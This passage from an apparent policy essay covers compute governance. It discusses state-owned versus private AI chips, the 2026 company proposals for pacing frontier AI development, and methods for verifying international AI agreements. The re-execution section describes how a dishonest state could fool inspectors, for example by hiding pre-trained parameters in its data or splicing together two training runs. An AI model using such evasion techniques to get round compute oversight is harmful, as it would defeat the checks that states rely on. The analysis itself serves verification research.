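*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls instead for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities without owning them. Governments can also choose domestically between owning chips and inspecting those that companies own. Brundage's plan doesn't require state ownership either, since companies could share electricity and guards supplied by a government while keeping their own chips.

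Most of the tools that Sastry and colleagues list under visibility and enforcement work on private data centres. They include reports of large training runs and checks by cloud companies on their largest customers, both of which Whittlestone and colleagues had urged the UK to adopt. A government can also require chipmakers to register each sale. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, for billing. They can also see how much internet traffic a cluster handles, which helps to distinguish training from serving users.

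Heim and colleagues at GovAI developed this idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). According to the summary on GovAI's *Lennart Heim* page, cloud companies can secure AI systems and keep records for policymakers. In the paper, they also verify what customers do and act against those who break the rules.

Customer checks by cloud providers, however, would not cover Google and Meta, which train models in their own data centres. Many other leading developers depend on a cloud company that has also invested in them, so the provider may profit from the customer it is supposed to report. A government would need to impose duties on developers directly and have inspectors who don't work for the developer or the cloud provider.

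The American rules that Sastry and colleagues described came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to report large computing clusters and training runs above 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times the compute used for GPT-3. It also provided for checks on foreign cloud customers. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, noted that states have since led on AI regulation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, whoever owns the chips they use.

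Oversight requires legal powers and competent inspectors, but not ownership. Rules that covered only public machines would miss most of the largest systems, which companies own. Ownership does help with allocation, because a government that owns chips can assign them to projects no customer would pay for and attach conditions to their use without passing a law. If the government trained frontier models on those chips, it would need an independent inspector.

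### The companies' pacing proposals of 2026

No government has set up a compute reserve, but in 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies proposed other ways to control the pace of AI development. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

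Under Amodei's plan, a company that had built a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait, and the government could block training or deployment that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and, Lotz reported, delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training.)

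Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effects of several delays using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every model improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait over the same period by about two weeks. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because the company's other research would continue. A compute reserve has a similar weakness, since researchers can keep improving algorithms on the chips they already have.

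OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published in November, calls for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI favours measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

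A reserve would at least be easy to measure. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) classes restrictions on compute as "input limits", which are easy to measure and agree on but also seem easy to game. Lifland prefers another input limit, a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. The cap would cover chips already installed, without the government having to buy any. But inspectors would have to distinguish research from other work on private machines, whereas a reserve would only require counting the chips it releases.

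The proposals also differ over who sets the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's plan answers part of this objection by giving an agency power over the waiting period. That agency would need to know which models a company's researchers were using, and Amodei would require every frontier company to give outside evaluators the kind of access that METR has at Anthropic. The plan would give a government more control over existing chips than a reserve could, without having to buy new ones.

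## State-held compute and the verification of international agreements

Amodei's plan would slow down companies in one country. A government that accepted such limits would want to know whether rival states had done the same. The third reason for public compute is that it might help states verify agreements with one another.

### What a state would have to prove

Suppose that two states agree to test every very large model for dangerous abilities before putting it to wide use. Each must then convince the other of four things, which Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out as separate goals:

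- The training runs and other large jobs it has declared happened as described.
- The declared models, data and code follow the rules.
- Its known data centres did no other large job.
- It has no large hidden data centre.

A cheating state needs only one gap, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest check.

Satellites can help mainly with the fourth goal, though a state could build underground at extra cost. As Sastry and colleagues point out, most large data centres hold general-purpose computers rather than AI supercomputers, and many rent their machines to customers. Even at the chip level, the instructions are so basic that they look much the same whether the model is permitted or banned. Testing a state's public AI products would miss any model that it keeps for its own use.

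Rivals may assume the worst about compute they can't explain. Sastry and colleagues compare this to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missile strength created political pressure in the US to build more missiles.

### Trust through joint investment

Sastry and colleagues suggest that a "CERN for AI" could build trust between rivals in steps. Each state would contribute a modest amount of compute, see whether the others matched it, and then contribute more. Each contribution would leave a state with less compute for a secret project of similar size. A state worried about the joint project's safety could withhold its next contribution.

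Early commitments provide the least assurance, when the states trust each other least. A state with 1,000,000 chips that commits 200,000 could still hide a project four times as large as its contribution. A secret project is guaranteed to be smaller than the contribution only once the state has committed more than half of its chips.

The argument also assumes that the others know the state's total. If it has 1,300,000 chips and they believe it has 1,000,000, a commitment of 600,000 looks like a majority but leaves 700,000 unaccounted for. Public data are far too incomplete to rule out an error of that size, since even Pilz and colleagues' dataset omits most of the world's capacity. An international chip registry could track new chips from the factory, and Sastry and colleagues think that secretly building a factory for advanced chips would be extremely hard. Chips already sold are harder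 to trace, and a state can also rent chips abroad. Contributing money would prove even less than contributing chips, because a government can raise more money.

A secret project could be dangerous without matching the joint one, because a member that learns the joint project's methods may be able to repeat its results with fewer chips. Inspectors would still have to count the chips, though joint investment could then add to trust.

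Some joint projects would exclude rivals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allies that would pool money for very large training runs and could complement or replace national schemes such as the NAIRR and AIRR. A partnership without China would let its members share costs, but it would not give either side this kind of assurance about the other.

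### Six ways to check

Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and Lennart Heim of RAND, an American research organisation, wrote *Verifying International Agreements on AI* with Oliver Marks of the University of Bristol and Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. RAND published the paper in July 2025 as a working paper, a format it uses to invite comments before formal review. A RAND centre initiated the work and paid for it from its own income and philanthropic gifts.

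Baker and colleagues assume a determined government that can enlist its chip designers, cloud companies and AI developers to help it cheat. They consider only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, partly because checking much smaller ones would mean intruding on consumer hardware. They also assume that someone else has written sensible rules and will deal with any state that breaks them.

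Drawing on existing research and 18 expert interviews, they describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle cover all four goals by itself:

- Security features in chips. The chips keep signed records of what they have run. This gives the clearest view, but researchers have repeatedly broken such features, and replacing four million insecure H100s would cost about $120 billion.
- Network taps. Devices copy a random sample of the data that passes between chips. The strongest version would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips.
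- Analogue sensors. Meters record power use and similar signals, and inspectors compare them with what the declared work should need.
- Whistleblower programmes. Employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors control, so their employer can't tell which of them reported something.
- Interviews. Employees who are hiding a violation may contradict one another.
- National intelligence. Spying doesn't need the other state's cooperation, but third countries may find the results hard to confirm.

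The last three could start soonest. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google named 1,254 to Gemini, so a large violation might involve many people who could reveal it. But a state could rely on a small group of carefully vetted staff, and automation may reduce the number of people it needs.

Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The open problems include using intercepted data to work out everything a cluster has run, predicting how much power a given job should use, and building tamper-proof server cases. The budgets they found were small. Funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on one family of devices based on network taps, and announced another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025.

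Others have been somewhat more optimistic. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, although some would need major investment in equipment. The Initiative expects that checks on AI in data centres could be possible within a few years with serious effort. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical inspections can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet. However, inspectors who see more of a data centre also have more chances to learn its secrets.

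### Rerunning part of a training run

Re-execution means rerunning part of a reported computation to check that it was what its operator said. Baker and colleagues pair it with the analogue sensors, which can show how heavily the chips were used but not whether they ran the declared computation.

During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints. The state being checked puts its code, data and checkpoints on a secure machine. Inspectors pick segments of the run at random, load the checkpoint at the start of each one, repeat the training and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

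Suppose a run has 10,000 segments and the state has falsified 1% of them. If inspectors rerun 300 chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, provided that reruns match exactly. This takes 3% of the original compute. If the state saved checkpoints ten times as often, 300 reruns would give the same chance using 0.3% of the original compute. Smaller frauds are harder to catch. If 0.1% of segments were falsified, inspectors would have only a 26% chance of catching one with 300 reruns, and would need about 3,000 to get back to 95%.

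Reruns don't always match the original exactly, because chips round numbers as they calculate, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. Inspectors could allow for small differences, but if honestly reported segments still failed the comparison 1% of the time, rerunning 300 segments of an honestly reported run would have a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

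Baker and colleagues think exact matches are feasible for a finished model answering questions if both sides use whole-number arithmetic, the same rounding rules and the same random seeds. For training, they cite experiments in which random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

A perfect match can also be misleading. A dishonest state could submit code that, instead of training the model, copies in parameters prepared earlier and hidden in the data. The rerun would copy the same parameters and match. The state could also join the records of two different runs. Only the segment at the join would fail to match, and inspectors who rerun 300 of 10,000 segments have a 3% chance of picking it. Inspectors could respond by examining the code, checking every segment for sudden jumps in the parameters, or requiring the state to use its training data in a random order. Requiring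 a random order doesn't work when the model generates its own data during training, and researchers have tested such defences only a little.

Re-execution also does not reveal work that the state left out of its declaration. To detect such work, inspectors would estimate how many chip-hours the declared work needed and compare that with the total available. If they assumed that the chips ran at 40% of peak speed but the state had reached 50%, the declared work would have needed only four-fifths of the estimated time. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, the state could have used the equivalent of 20,000 for undeclared work.

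### Whether ownership matters

In Baker and colleagues' scheme, the party being checked can be a company or a government. They say they don't examine which organisations should do the checking, and they don't discuss whether state ownership of data centres would make verification easier. Their reasoning suggests state ownership would make little technical difference, because they already assume that a government can make private companies lie for it.

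Ownership might matter in other ways, though this too goes beyond what they argue. When someone uses a private data centre to break an agreement, other states have to work out whether to blame the cloud company, its customer or the government. A state that runs its own data centre can't blame a company. But it could choose the staff for their loyalty, which would weaken the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

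A host state that supplied the machine used to check its compliance could rig it. Inspectors who supply the machine can buy chips from makers they trust and compare results across several makers, but the machine will hold the host's most valuable models. Baker and colleagues therefore propose splitting control. The inspectors would provide and guard the computers, while the host would control the surrounding room, block radio signals and search people as they left. Only a small amount of information, such as a pass or fail result, would get out.

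A neutral body might be easier to trust with secrets than a rival state, but it would take longer to set up and lack a great power's intelligence services. Nuclear arms control has used both models. The US and the Soviet Union checked each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects on behalf of many states and has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. A compromise would be a national office that hired citizens of third countries to conduct interviews.

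The checking machine may be the best use for public compute in an international agreement, although none of these works makes that case. Repeating 3% of a run that used 100,000 chips for 100 days would take 3,000 similar chips 100 days, and Isambard-AI has a little under twice that many. A government could afford this, but it couldn't simply borrow a university's supercomputer, because both sides would have to control access to the machine, which might also need the same type of chip as the data centre under inspection.

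### Secrets and jurisdiction

AI companies can keep their training compute secret even from most of their own staff. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator holding these figures for every developer would be a particularly attractive target for spies. They add that government data centres may be especially sensitive, military ones most of all. If so, state ownership could make verification harder, because a government that ran civilian and military AI in the same building would have a strong reason to keep inspectors out.

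In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that traditional arms control suits AI, because civilian and military systems are often identical and checking them would expose both economic and military secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel and set standards, such as distinct hardware, that make military systems recognisable.

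Nuclear history gives some grounds for hope. Baker and colleagues, citing Baker's 2023 study of nuclear arms control, note that the US and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and that hosts accompanied foreign inspectors throughout their visits. The comparison is imperfect because a stolen model is ready to use, while knowing where a missile is doesn't let anyone copy it.

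States also have to agree on which of them is responsible for a data centre. The country where it stands, the home country of the company that operates it and the countries of its users can all claim authority. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the US. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but 48% by investment value, which they used as a rough proxy for computing capacity. They could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects.

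Control depends on enforcement and the company's cooperation as well as on a legal claim. A government that pays for a data centre but hires a foreign operator might therefore need another state's help to prove what the machines did. An agreement would have to say which state must declare such a site, because otherwise each might leave it to the other. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) urges governments to decide which AI work can go in which countries, and on what conditions, before today's investments become too costly to reverse.

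### RAND's position and the first trials

RAND has published work on verification, chip controls and secure data centres, but does not appear to have argued that governments should own AI compute. RAND's *AI and Geopolitics* describes, without recommending, a future in which the US government, alarmed by AI's dangers, takes over the country's AI computing through nationalisation and regulation. It mentions an arms race as one possible result. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends special facilities for national security and emergency response, but their purpose is to protect models from hostile states, so foreign inspectors would presumably find them hard to enter.

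Practical tests have begun on a small scale. The UK's AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined that used security features in chips to keep the safety tests and the model confidential. In 2026 the engineering firm Amodo was building a pilot system that combines re-execution with network taps on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. A start-up called Lucid Computing was running a testbed for attacks on verification methods. These trials can expose design faults, but they use far fewer chips than the clusters of thousands that an agreement would cover.

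Governments have moved more slowly. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to prepare to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended using the US-China AI dialogue to prepare verification measures. That dialogue came out of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Beijing had announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington had not yet issued a matching statement.
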